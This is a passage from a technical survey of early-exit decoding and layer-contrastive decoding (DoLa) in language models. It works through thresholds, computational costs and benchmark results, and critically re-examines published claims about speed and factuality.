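Here $t$ is the position in the output, $N$ is the maximum length, and $\tau$ sets how fast the threshold falls. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\tau$ is 4, the threshold starts at 0.73 and ends at about 0.63.

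One experiment measured how much computation a perfect confidence score could save by letting the decoder exit at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's. On news summaries, the decoder needed an average of only 1.53 layers per token. But the model had been fine-tuned to predict the next token from every layer, and even its first decoder layer could use the encoder's finished output for the prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary models such as GPT-2 or Llama, which have no separate encoder. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning in Early-Exit LLMs* (2024) found that, in a larger T5, the final token rose through the rankings more slowly across layers without this fine-tuning.

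### Limiting the loss in quality

CALM chooses its threshold with a statistical test. The user first sets a tolerance $\delta$, such as an average dissimilarity of 0.1 between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure then runs the model on $n$ sample prompts at a series of thresholds, starting with the strictest. At each one, it tests the hypothesis that the true average dissimilarity exceeds $\delta$. If the measured average $\hat{E}$ is below $\delta$, a simple version of the p-value is:

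$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the average dissimilarity is 0.06 at a threshold of 0.85. Then $p$ is 0.04, which is below 0.05, so the threshold passes. If the average at the next threshold, 0.80, is 0.07, $p$ is 0.17. The procedure stops there and uses 0.85, even though 0.07 is within the tolerance. Stopping at the first failure limits the chance of accepting a bad threshold to 5%, however many thresholds are on the list. If even the strictest threshold fails, the model runs every layer.

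The guarantee has a 95% chance of holding over random draws of the sample prompts. It assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. It covers only the average, so individual outputs can be much worse.

The table shows the average number of decoder layers per token with a tolerance of 0.1, and the estimated speed-up of the whole model in brackets.

| Task | Top-two gap | Cosine similarity | Classifier |
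|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 5.73 (1.41×) | 8.00 (1.00×) | 7.16 (1.42×) |
| English–French translation | 3.35 (2.01×) | 7.68 (1.00×) | 5.50 (2.05×) |
| Questions about a passage | 1.65 (1.63×) | 2.00 (1.68×) | 2.59 (1.10×) |

The gap needed the fewest layers on all three tasks. Cosine similarity saved almost nothing on the tasks with longer outputs, probably because, like angular distance in pruning, it can miss small changes that alter the top token. The largest speed-up, 3.53×, came from using the gap on summaries with a different tolerance, based on quality relative to reference summaries. These results are from 2022 and a small model, and later models have been harder to shorten.

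### What an exit costs

The classifier was about as fast as the gap on summaries and translation, although it used more layers. The gap takes a lot of computation because it requires a probability for every vocabulary token at every layer the model might exit from. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, one multiplication by the unembedding takes as much computation as about five layers, according to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning in Early-Exit LLMs*, CALM with the gap used about half the layers but roughly twice as many arithmetic operations as the full model. Some of the extra work can run in parallel with the next layer, which reduces the time it adds.

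One remedy is to compute the full distribution only in the first layer or two, then consider only the most probable tokens in later layers. When the fine-tuned T5 answered questions about a passage, the token it finally predicted was among the top ten at the second layer in 95% of cases. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning in Early-Exit LLMs* kept 64 tokens. With a strict threshold, this cut the operations per token by a factor of seven without lowering the score, but the time spent computing confidence fell by only 17%.

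Skipping layers also leaves gaps in what later tokens can attend to. At each layer, attention uses cached vectors, called keys and values, from all earlier positions. If the model exits at layer 3 when it predicts "stove", layers 4 to 8 have no keys and values for the position of "the". CALM copies layer 3's vector to the skipped layers, each of which computes its own keys and values from it. In the experiment with the perfect score, this hardly affected the summaries, which scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with a reference) against 38.32 for the full model. Copying the exit layer's keys and values instead lowered the score to 23.02. Each layer's attention evidently needs keys and values in its own format.

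*River-LLM* (2026) describes several alternatives, including recomputing the missing entries when a later token needs them, hiding them from attention, and restricting the layers at which later tokens may exit. Every approach has a drawback. *FlexEE* (2026) points out that even copying the vector upwards requires loading the skipped layers' weights, which is slow on devices that can't keep the whole model in fast memory.

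Early exit is also harder on servers, because they process requests in batches and the requests in a batch are rarely ready to exit at the same layer. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) tested three rules for when a whole batch should exit, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained for early exit. Exiting when any token was ready, or when most were, lost most of the model's accuracy. Waiting until all were ready preserved accuracy, but the batch then almost never exited early.

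### Confident predictions that later change

An exit rule has to accept or reject a layer's prediction without access to the later layers' predictions. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) examines the original Llama 7B's predictions across layers as it completes a Python function. At one position, the model ranked "range" first as early as layer 7, switched to another prediction between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range", so exiting at layer 24 would have produced the wrong token even though exiting at layer 7 would have been right. Tokens in this example needed an average of 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. Some tokens that look easy, including the "for" that opens a loop, needed all 32 layers.

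False confidence in shallow layers is common enough that some methods correct for it. *SpecBound* (2026) divides the logits by a temperature that starts high and falls to 1 at the last layer $L$:

$$T_l = 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the temperature a quarter of the way through the model is 1.75. For the kettle logits of 4, 2 and 1, this lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.67, which could prevent an exit there. The correction applies equally to right and wrong predictions, so it also delays exits that would have been correct.

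Lioubashevski and colleagues compared exit rules on GPT2-XL, using news text. They based their own rule on their finding that top-ranked tokens tend to settle in order of rank. They trained a classifier to recognise from the residual stream whether the top token had settled, and exited at the first layer where the classifier predicted that it had. The table shows each rule's highest accuracy at predicting the next word. Speed-up is measured only in layers.

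| Exit rule | Accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | 35.9% | 1.126× |
| Cosine similarity | 37.5% | 1.003× |
| Classifier for settled top token | 40.0% | 1.185× |

The new classifier was both more accurate and faster. Cosine similarity's best accuracy was higher than the gap's, but only because that result came from running almost every layer. At a speed-up of 1.125×, its accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the gap's. It is also very sensitive to the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.995 to 0.986 raised the speed-up to 1.5× but cut accuracy to 25.6%.

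The comparison left out CALM's trained classifier, the most similar method, which is also trained to predict whether the top token will change. The experiments still ran the skipped layers to fill the cache, so the results don't include errors from missing keys and values. Even under these favourable conditions, the best rule saved only about a sixth of the layers.

### Training a model to exit early

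Elhoushi and colleagues concluded that models need training to make their predictions in earlier layers. Their method, LayerSkip, randomly skips layers during training, at a rate that rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last. The middle layer's rate is about 41% of the maximum. The loss also rewards correct next-token predictions from intermediate layers, which all use the model's single unembedding. Training every layer to predict at every step was slow and made the last layer less accurate, so LayerSkip applies this part of the loss to different layers at different steps.

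LayerSkip also checks its intermediate predictions. The model drafts several tokens using only its first layers, then runs the remaining layers on all of them at once and corrects any that the full model would not have chosen. A bad intermediate prediction therefore slows generation but doesn't change the text. Checking a group of tokens is faster than generating them one by one, and the check reuses the keys and values computed during drafting. Speed-ups on Llama models ranged from 1.34× to 2.16×.

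### Fewer opportunities in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked whether newer models still offer much to gain without such training. Their early-exit adaptability score combines the share of layers that an exit would skip with the similarity between that layer's output and the final one. For an exit at layer $l$ of $L$:

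$$A_l = \tilde{S}_l^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-l}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

$\tilde{S}_l$ is the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of similarity and savings. The outputs can be of different kinds, but Wei and colleagues chose logits because exit rules based on logits were the most sensitive to the threshold. If layer 16 of 32 has a rescaled similarity of 0.72 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then $A_{16}$ is 0.6. The model's score is the average of $A_l$ over all layers before the last.

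The evaluation covered 19 models. Scores in the Llama family fell from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.46 for Llama3-8B and 0.44 for Llama 3.3, then rose slightly to 0.47 for Llama 4 Scout. Gemma 3, Ministral 3 and Nemotron-Cascade scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Models trained for early exit scored higher, including a LayerSkip version of Llama3-8B at 0.54.

Wei and colleagues also estimated how many layers could be skipped in six models. They exited at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final layer's. This is possible only in an experiment, because it requires running the whole model first to get the final logits. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5%.

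| Model | Score | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The decline is much less regular than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's score rose from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 over three generations, and GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model, had the highest score. Llama2-7B is the only ordinary transformer from 2023 in the comparison, so the claim of a general decline depends heavily on it.

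Wei and colleagues suggest that better training recipes have left fewer redundant layers. In early checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the intermediate layers' similarity to the final output rose fairly evenly with depth, but by the end of training it stayed low throughout the middle layers. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B also came to resemble its final output at a later layer than the base version did, which they attribute to instruction tuning directly optimising the final output.

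They also found that larger models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families mostly scored higher, perhaps because their extra layers are more redundant. The type of task had only a weak effect.

Wei and colleagues' conclusions about architecture are less secure. They report that ordinary transformers suit early exit better than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, and better than state space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models form their final prediction in deeper layers, and that each layer of a state space model depends closely on the ones before. But they compare only one model of each type. In the full list, GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the state space model Mamba2-7B scored 0.48, above Llama3-8B.

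The score may vary little even when similarity varies a lot. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the rescaling turns a similarity of −1 into 0, a 32-layer model with perfect similarity at every layer would score about 0.67, and one with zero similarity at every intermediate layer would still score about 0.47. Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of agreement between predictions. Halving every logit leaves the similarity at 1 but lowers confidence. Adding 10 to every logit in the kettle example changes no probabilities, but if "stove" and "table" then swap places, the similarity is still 0.99. Wei and colleagues propose that GPT-OSS-20B's probabilities settle early, but a high similarity doesn't show this.

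For the same reason, the savings in the table are not a true upper limit. The model always chose its top-ranked token, so exiting at any layer whose top-ranked token matched the final layer's would have reproduced the full model's text exactly. That rule could have skipped many more layers, as it did in the Llama 7B example. Qwen3-8B scored almost as high as Llama2-7B but skipped far fewer layers on MMLU, so the score is an unreliable guide to savings. The tests used 100 prompts per dataset, and Qwen2-7B's full-depth accuracy on MMLU was 24%, about what guessing would give.

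Some of the apparent decline may also come from the readout, because Wei and colleagues applied each model's own unembedding directly to intermediate vectors, a method with the same weaknesses as the logit lens. The models' tolerance for pruning is not conclusive evidence about early exiting, because pruned models usually keep the last layer, which an early exit skips.

### Agreement with the full model or correctness

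A trained readout can allow more early exits. Kaplan fitted an affine map, much like a tuned lens, at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model exited there if the readout's top probability exceeded a threshold. Kaplan counted a token from an early exit as acceptable if it belonged to the smallest set of tokens that together had 90% of the full model's probability. For each kind of text, Kaplan found the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early-exit tokens were acceptable.

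| Prompts | Threshold needed | Tokens exiting early | Tokens exiting at a shared threshold of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 0.62 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 56.8% | 21.8% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Python functions | 0.93 | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

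The same intermediate confidence can therefore mean different things on different texts. The English and Chinese prompts covered the same sixty topics, so the language alone made a large difference. The readout's performance also depended on the text it was fitted on. In a smaller Qwen model, a readout fitted only on prose produced acceptable tokens 66% of the time on prose but 17% on code. A readout fitted on prose, code and extraction together did almost as well on each as one fitted only on that type of text.

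Early exit did badly on arithmetic, even though arithmetic looks ideal for it by this measure. Kaplan gave three models sixty arithmetic problems that all three solved when run in full. With early exit, in the configuration that agreed best with the full model, they each solved between 10 and 28 of them.

The measure can miss such failures because it averages over tokens. If 90 words of routine explanation match the full model and 10 digits don't, agreement is 90% even though the answer is wrong. Near misses also count as agreement. If the full model gives "7" a probability of 0.85 and "8" a probability of 0.10, the set must include both to reach 0.90, so an early "8" is counted as acceptable.

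Kaplan presents this as a conflict between agreement and correctness. But the full models had solved all sixty problems, so every wrong answer under early exit was also a disagreement with the full model. Comparing whole answers would have revealed the problem. If early exit and the full model give the same answer to 95% of questions, their accuracies can't differ by more than five percentage points.

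Matching the full model's output and being correct are conflicting goals when the full model is wrong, because an early exit can improve correctness by producing a different answer. CALM lets users set a tolerance for either the difference from the full model's text, which requires no reference answers, or the loss of quality relative to reference answers. In one example, a lower threshold produced a summary that was further from the full model's version but closer to the reference.

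### Early exit against misleading context

When a prompt contains false demonstrations, matching the full model's answer can be the wrong goal, because the later layers may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses early exit to limit the harm from such prompts. Its baseline is the same model's zero-shot answer, given without the demonstrations or supporting text.

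On classification tasks, the model exits at the first layer where the probability of the top label reaches the threshold. If no layer qualifies, it uses the zero-shot answer. The method allows exits only in the second half of the network, because earlier layers were often confident in wrong answers. Measuring confidence by entropy or by the gap between the top two probabilities, instead of by the top probability, made no significant difference to whether the method controlled the risk.

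The loss on each question is the error with the context minus the error without it. It is 1 if the context spoils a correct answer, −1 if it repairs a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Wynn and colleagues choose the threshold with the same testing framework as CALM, so that the average loss stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$ with high probability. The framework requires losses between 0 and 1. CALM meets this requirement by replacing negative losses with zero, but Wynn and colleagues rescale the loss and the tolerance together:

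$$\ell' = \frac{\ell + 1}{2}, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon + 1}{2}$$

Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the context makes 8 wrong and corrects 20. The average loss is −0.12, well below a tolerance of 0.05. If the corrections counted as zero, the average would be 0.08, which is above the tolerance, and the threshold would fail. Rescaling therefore allows more exits, but it also lets benefits on some prompts offset harm on others.

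They tested eight classification tasks on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and the LayerSkip version of each. Half the prompts had correct demonstrations, and half had permuted labels like those Halawi and colleagues used. The labels were arbitrary words, such as "river" for world news, and the prompt stated what each word meant. The false demonstrations therefore contradicted an explicit instruction, so the correct answer is clearer than in the earlier experiments. In a ninth task, T5-Large answered questions about passages, including misleading questions that human annotators had paired with passages that didn't answer them. GPT-5 supplied the reference answers for the misleading questions.

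The average loss stayed within the tolerance for every model and task. At a tolerance of 0.05, rescaling used 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than replacing negative losses with zero. On the passage questions, T5-Large fell back on its zero-shot answer more often in misleading cases (3.0%) than in others (0.9%), but it still left nearly all the misleading cases to the exit rule. When it did fall back in a misleading case, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

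The guarantee does not cover harmful contexts separately. In some tests, the average loss on prompts with false demonstrations exceeded the tolerance even when negative losses counted as zero. The guarantee also assumes that the sample used to choose the threshold has the same mixture of helpful and harmful contexts as later prompts. Wynn and colleagues tried mixtures with between 5% and 90% false demonstrations, but in each test they used the same mixture to choose the threshold and to evaluate it. If misleading prompts later became much more common, the guarantee would no longer apply.

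## Contrasting early and late layers to improve factuality

Layer-contrastive decoding runs every layer, unlike early exit, which accepts a confident intermediate prediction in place of the final one. It compares the final prediction with one from an earlier layer and favours the tokens whose probability has risen between the two. Chuang, Xie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Decoding by Contrasting Layers, in *DoLa* (2023) to make a model's answers more factual without retraining the model or giving it documents to consult.

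### Why a rising probability might indicate a fact

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Washington State is". "Seattle" fits the sentence and is the state's best-known city, so it may have a high probability at every layer. "Olympia", the correct answer, may gain most of its probability in the higher layers, where Chuang and colleagues think the model adds factual knowledge. If they are right, the token that gains the most probability in those layers is more likely to be correct than the token with the highest final probability.

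They tested LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta's first LLaMA series, by reading a prediction from every second layer and measuring its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final layer's prediction. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, the divergence stayed high into the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". It was small from the middle layers onwards for words like "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question.

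They also ran the model on 3,250 examples from a dataset with labelled names, and recorded which layer's prediction differed most from the final layer's. This was one of layers 20 to 30 for 59% of tokens in names and 22% of other tokens. For the other tokens, it was usually layer 0, the word vectors that enter the first transformer layer.

Predictions of names often keep changing until the late layers, but this doesn't show that they become more accurate. Names are hard to predict, and Gupta and colleagues found that nouns generally settle in later layers than words like "the". In cases of overthinking, the late layers raise the probability of a wrong answer, and a method that boosts tokens whose probability rises late would make that answer even more likely.

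### From two distributions to one token

At each step, DoLa compares the final distribution $q_N$ with the intermediate prediction $q_j$ from each layer in a set of candidates $J$. The candidate with the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence becomes the premature layer $M$:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in J}\; \text{JSD}\bigl(q_N \,\|\, q_j\bigr)$$

The idea is to find a layer after which the prediction changes a lot. Each token $x$ then gets a score, which is the log of the ratio between its final and premature probabilities:

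$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the condition filters out implausible tokens. Chuang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so a token stays eligible only if its final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the leading token's. They took the log ratio and the filter from contrastive decoding, an earlier method that compares a large model with a smaller one.

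The table works through the Washington example with invented numbers, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

| Token | Final probability | Premature probability | Ratio | Eligible | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Tacoma | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 | No | 0 |

The probability of "Seattle" hasn't changed between the two layers, so its score is zero. The probability of "Olympia" has quadrupled, so it wins. The probability of "Tacoma" has risen by a factor of 40, and it would win with a probability of 0.89 if it were eligible, but its final probability of 0.04 is below the cut-off of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. If "Seattle" and "Olympia" each had a final probability of 0.35, the cut-off would be 0.035 and DoLa would answer "Tacoma".

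The filter also protects tokens that are easy to predict. A token with a probability of 0.95 at both layers has a score of zero, so without the filter, any rare token whose probability rose even slightly between the two layers would have a higher score.

The 0.80 for "Olympia" reflects how much the token's probability grew compared with that of the competing token, so it is not the model's confidence in the usual sense. The method does nothing to make this number match how often such answers are right.

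Now suppose the premature layer gives "Seattle" and "Olympia" the same probability, 0.001. Their ratios are 500 and 400, which normalize to 0.56 and 0.44. These are the same proportions as their final probabilities, so the contrast has no effect. The same happens whenever the premature layer gives every eligible token the same probability. If the premature prediction is identical to the final one, every ratio is 1 and the contrast erases the ranking. DoLa can correct a wrong answer only if the probability of the wrong token relative to the right one is higher in the premature layer than in the final layer.

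Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences, especially when the model writes out long reasoning. So they added a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Common implementations divide positive scores by the penalty and multiply negative ones by it, so the score of a repeated "Olympia" would drop from 1.39 to 1.16. The penalty improved DoLa's results on two reasoning tests but made ordinary decoding worse.

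### Which layers to contrast

For LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues split the layers into two ranges, 0 to 15 and 16 to 31, and used only the even-numbered layers in each as candidates. They split the 80-layer LLaMA-65B into four ranges. For each task, they tried every range on validation questions and kept the best one.

The last range did best on TruthfulQA in all four model sizes. The first range did best on GSM8K and on FACTOR, where the model must pick the correct continuation of a passage from four options. Chuang and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's short answers consist mostly of key facts, while the longer texts contain many ordinary words that need no contrast with high layers. Their explanation may be right, but contrasting with the first range no longer isolates what the last layers add.

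One of the DoLa paper's controls is harder to reconcile with the method's premise. On TruthfulQA's MC1 measure, the share of questions on which the single correct option scores highest, LLaMA-7B got 25.6% with ordinary scoring and 32.2% with DoLa. It still got 31.6% when DoLa could contrast the final layer only with layer 0, whose vector represents just the current token. Almost all of the gain was therefore possible without reading any earlier transformer layer, so it doesn't depend on separating late factual knowledge from what those layers compute.

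DoLa's accuracy depends on which earlier layer it contrasts with the final one. On FACTOR's news passages, LLaMA-13B scored 61.1% with ordinary decoding, 62.5% with DoLa and 53.8% when the earlier layer was chosen at random. DoLa normally selects a layer for each token, but a fixed layer chosen on validation questions did slightly better in most TruthfulQA and FACTOR comparisons. With layer 30 fixed, LLaMA-7B reached 34.5% on TruthfulQA's MC1 metric.

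Chuang and colleagues prefer a changing layer to a fixed one because the best fixed layer varies between sets of problems. It was layer 10 for one random sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 for another. Some of that variation is probably noise, because LLaMA-7B solves only about a tenth of these problems.

### Results on the first LLaMA models

The table gives scores in per cent, first with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa. MC2 is the share of the listed answers' total probability that goes to the correct ones. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that each require several facts.

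| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
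| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The large gains were all on TruthfulQA, and on its MC1 metric only the smallest model improved by much. On the other tests, scores mostly changed by 1 to 4 points, and LLaMA-7B did slightly worse on GSM8K.

The row for written answers counts the answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged both truthful and informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a model can also improve its score by answering more often. LLaMA-33B gave that reply to 38.1% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 8.2% with DoLa. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, although Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently improves truthfulness.

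Of LLaMA-65B's 14.4-point gain, 4.1 points came from more truthful answers and 10.3 from fewer answers that were truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-7B's gain came mostly from more truthful answers, which rose from 30.4% to 42.1%. The repetition penalty may account for some of the drop in refusals, because the prompt contained "I have no comment" and common implementations penalise tokens from the prompt as well as generated ones.

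Chuang and colleagues also tested DoLa on two models outside the LLaMA family. MosaicML's MPT-7B rose from 26.6% to 46.0% on written TruthfulQA answers but fell from 8.3% to 8.0% on GSM8K. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, slightly below chance. The researchers suggest that a small model's layers are too alike for a contrast to help. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since near-identical predictions give ratios near 1 and erase the ranking. But DoLa picks the candidate layer that differs most from the final layer, which should make near-identical predictions less common.

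These models run all their layers anyway, so DoLa only adds a few multiplications by the unembedding. Time per token rose from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds for LLaMA-7B and from 321.6 to 324.9 for LLaMA-65B. The largest increase for any of the models was 8%.

The overhead would be larger for small models with large vocabularies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, applying the unembedding to seven candidate layers would take more computation than running all 28 layers, by Kaplan's estimate, though it would not necessarily take as long.

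### Tests on ten models

Four of the five models that DoLa improved belong to one family. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. They first compared four ranges of candidate layers with $\alpha$ at 0.1, then tried six values of $\alpha$ with the best range. They chose the settings that gave the highest MC1 on TruthfulQA and the highest accuracy on FACTOR, apparently using the same questions for which they report results, which would favour DoLa.

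| Model | MC2, ordinary | MC2, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 76% | 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 83% | 82% |
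| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 82% | 82% |

Only LLaMA-7B gained substantially on both tests. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA and lost on FACTOR, and most of the others hardly changed.

Qwen 2 72B's drop in MC2 from 0.63 to 0.46 somewhat exaggerates the damage. The lower score comes from setting $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gave this model its best MC1. At the usual 0.1, its MC2 was 0.60, still below the ordinary score. Some of the ordinary scores also differ between the main results and the appendix. For Qwen 2 7B, the main results give 0.58 and the appendix gives 0.49, so DoLa's 0.51 is a loss compared with the first and a small gain compared with the second. These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern.

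The filter affected the scores more than one might expect. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose to 0.52 with $\alpha$ at zero, which turns the filter off. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, its MC2 was 0.44 and its MC1 was 25.5%, no better than the 25.7% from ordinary decoding. Chuang and colleagues had reported an MC2 of 52.2% under the same kind of scoring, apparently with $\alpha$ at 0.1. The reason for the difference is unclear.

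Turning the filter off can also reduce accuracy, as the Washington example suggests. Pythia's accuracy on FACTOR fell from 46% with $\alpha$ at 0.1 to 28% with the filter off, which is close to guessing.

### A scoring method that rewarded long answers

The table gives LLaMA-7B an MC2 of 0.52 with DoLa, whereas the original figure was 0.64. The figures differ because Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax and scored a whole answer by adding up its tokens' raw scores $F$ instead of their log probabilities. They explain in an appendix that they left out the softmax only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, where doing so gave better results. Leaving it out accounts for half of LLaMA-7B's 23-point gain on MC2.

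Da Silva and colleagues traced the extra gain to answer length. Longer answers tend to get lower totals with log probabilities, but the raw scores were positive, so each additional token raised an answer's total.

The effect can be large enough to reverse which answer scores higher. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the premature layer spread its probability evenly over them, and so contributed no information, and the filter were off, each token's raw score would be its log probability plus log 32,000, or about 10.4. A correct answer of 12 tokens with an average log probability of −1.5 would normally total −18.0, and a wrong answer of 8 tokens with an average of −1.4 would total −11.2, so the wrong answer would get nearly all the probability. With the raw scores, the totals would be 106.8 and 72.0, and the correct answer would get nearly all of it.

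Da Silva and colleagues tested this by leaving out the contrast. They shifted the ordinary final logits so that the lowest was 20, then scored the answers without a softmax. The table shows the resulting MC2 scores.

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | No contrast, bonus for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
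| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

In the first four models, simply preferring longer answers does as well as DoLa with its original scoring, because the correct answer on TruthfulQA is often the longest. On MC1, the same preference gave LLaMA-7B 31.8%, equal to its best result with properly scored DoLa. So even a real gain of that size on this test is weak evidence of better access to facts.

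MC2 can be misleading in other ways. When Da Silva and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 in LLaMA-7B, MC2 rose from 0.52 to 0.56 while MC1 fell from 31.8% to 24.7%.

The length bias doesn't affect text that the model generates. When generating, DoLa compares the possible next tokens with one another, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to the gains of 12 to 17 points that Chuang and colleagues report in their abstract, which are for answers the model generates.

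### Why the contrast often changes nothing

For Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, the best TruthfulQA setting turned the filter off, and the results were almost identical to those without DoLa. Llama 3 8B's MC2 was 0.4884 in both cases. Such a close match in three models would be unlikely if DoLa had corrected some answers and spoiled others. The results look much more like the flat case in the Washington example, where dividing by equal probabilities leaves the final layer's ranking unchanged.

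Da Silva and colleagues offer a related explanation. They applied the logit lens to TruthfulQA questions and followed the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers across layers. Both stayed low through the earlier layers, then began to rise sharply at the same layer. DoLa requires a different pattern, in which the incorrect answer ("Seattle") is high from the start and the correct one ("Olympia") catches up. In OLMo's published training checkpoints, the shared rise had appeared by 100 billion tokens of a 2.75-trillion-token run.

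The contrast can still distinguish between tokens that start near zero and rise together. If "Seattle" rises from 0.01 to 0.50 and "Olympia" from 0.001 to 0.40, the ratios are 50 and 400, so DoLa picks "Olympia". The choice depends on the tenfold difference between the early probabilities, which is hard to see in a plot where both lie near zero. Da Silva and colleagues describe the same pattern in the models that DoLa helped, so it can't explain why LLaMA-7B gained and Llama 3 8B did not.

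The readout may be part of the problem. As they write it, their logit lens multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding without the final normalisation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, distributes DoLa code that does the same. If the stream's vector is short in the early layers, all the resulting logits are close to zero and the prediction is almost flat, whatever information the vector contains. DoLa chooses the layer whose prediction diverges most from the final one, so it would tend to choose a layer with a flat prediction when the final prediction is confident. Normalising the vectors first would test this explanation, but it wouldn't remove the logit lens's bias for or against particular tokens. DoLa passes that bias on to the output when it divides by the lens's probabilities.

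A further measurement by Da Silva and colleagues is at least compatible with this. They define the "apathy" of the stream $r$ towards an added vector $h$ as:

$$A(r, h) = \left(1 + \frac{r \cdot h}{\|r\|\,\|h\|}\right)\bigl(\|r\| - \|h\|\bigr)$$

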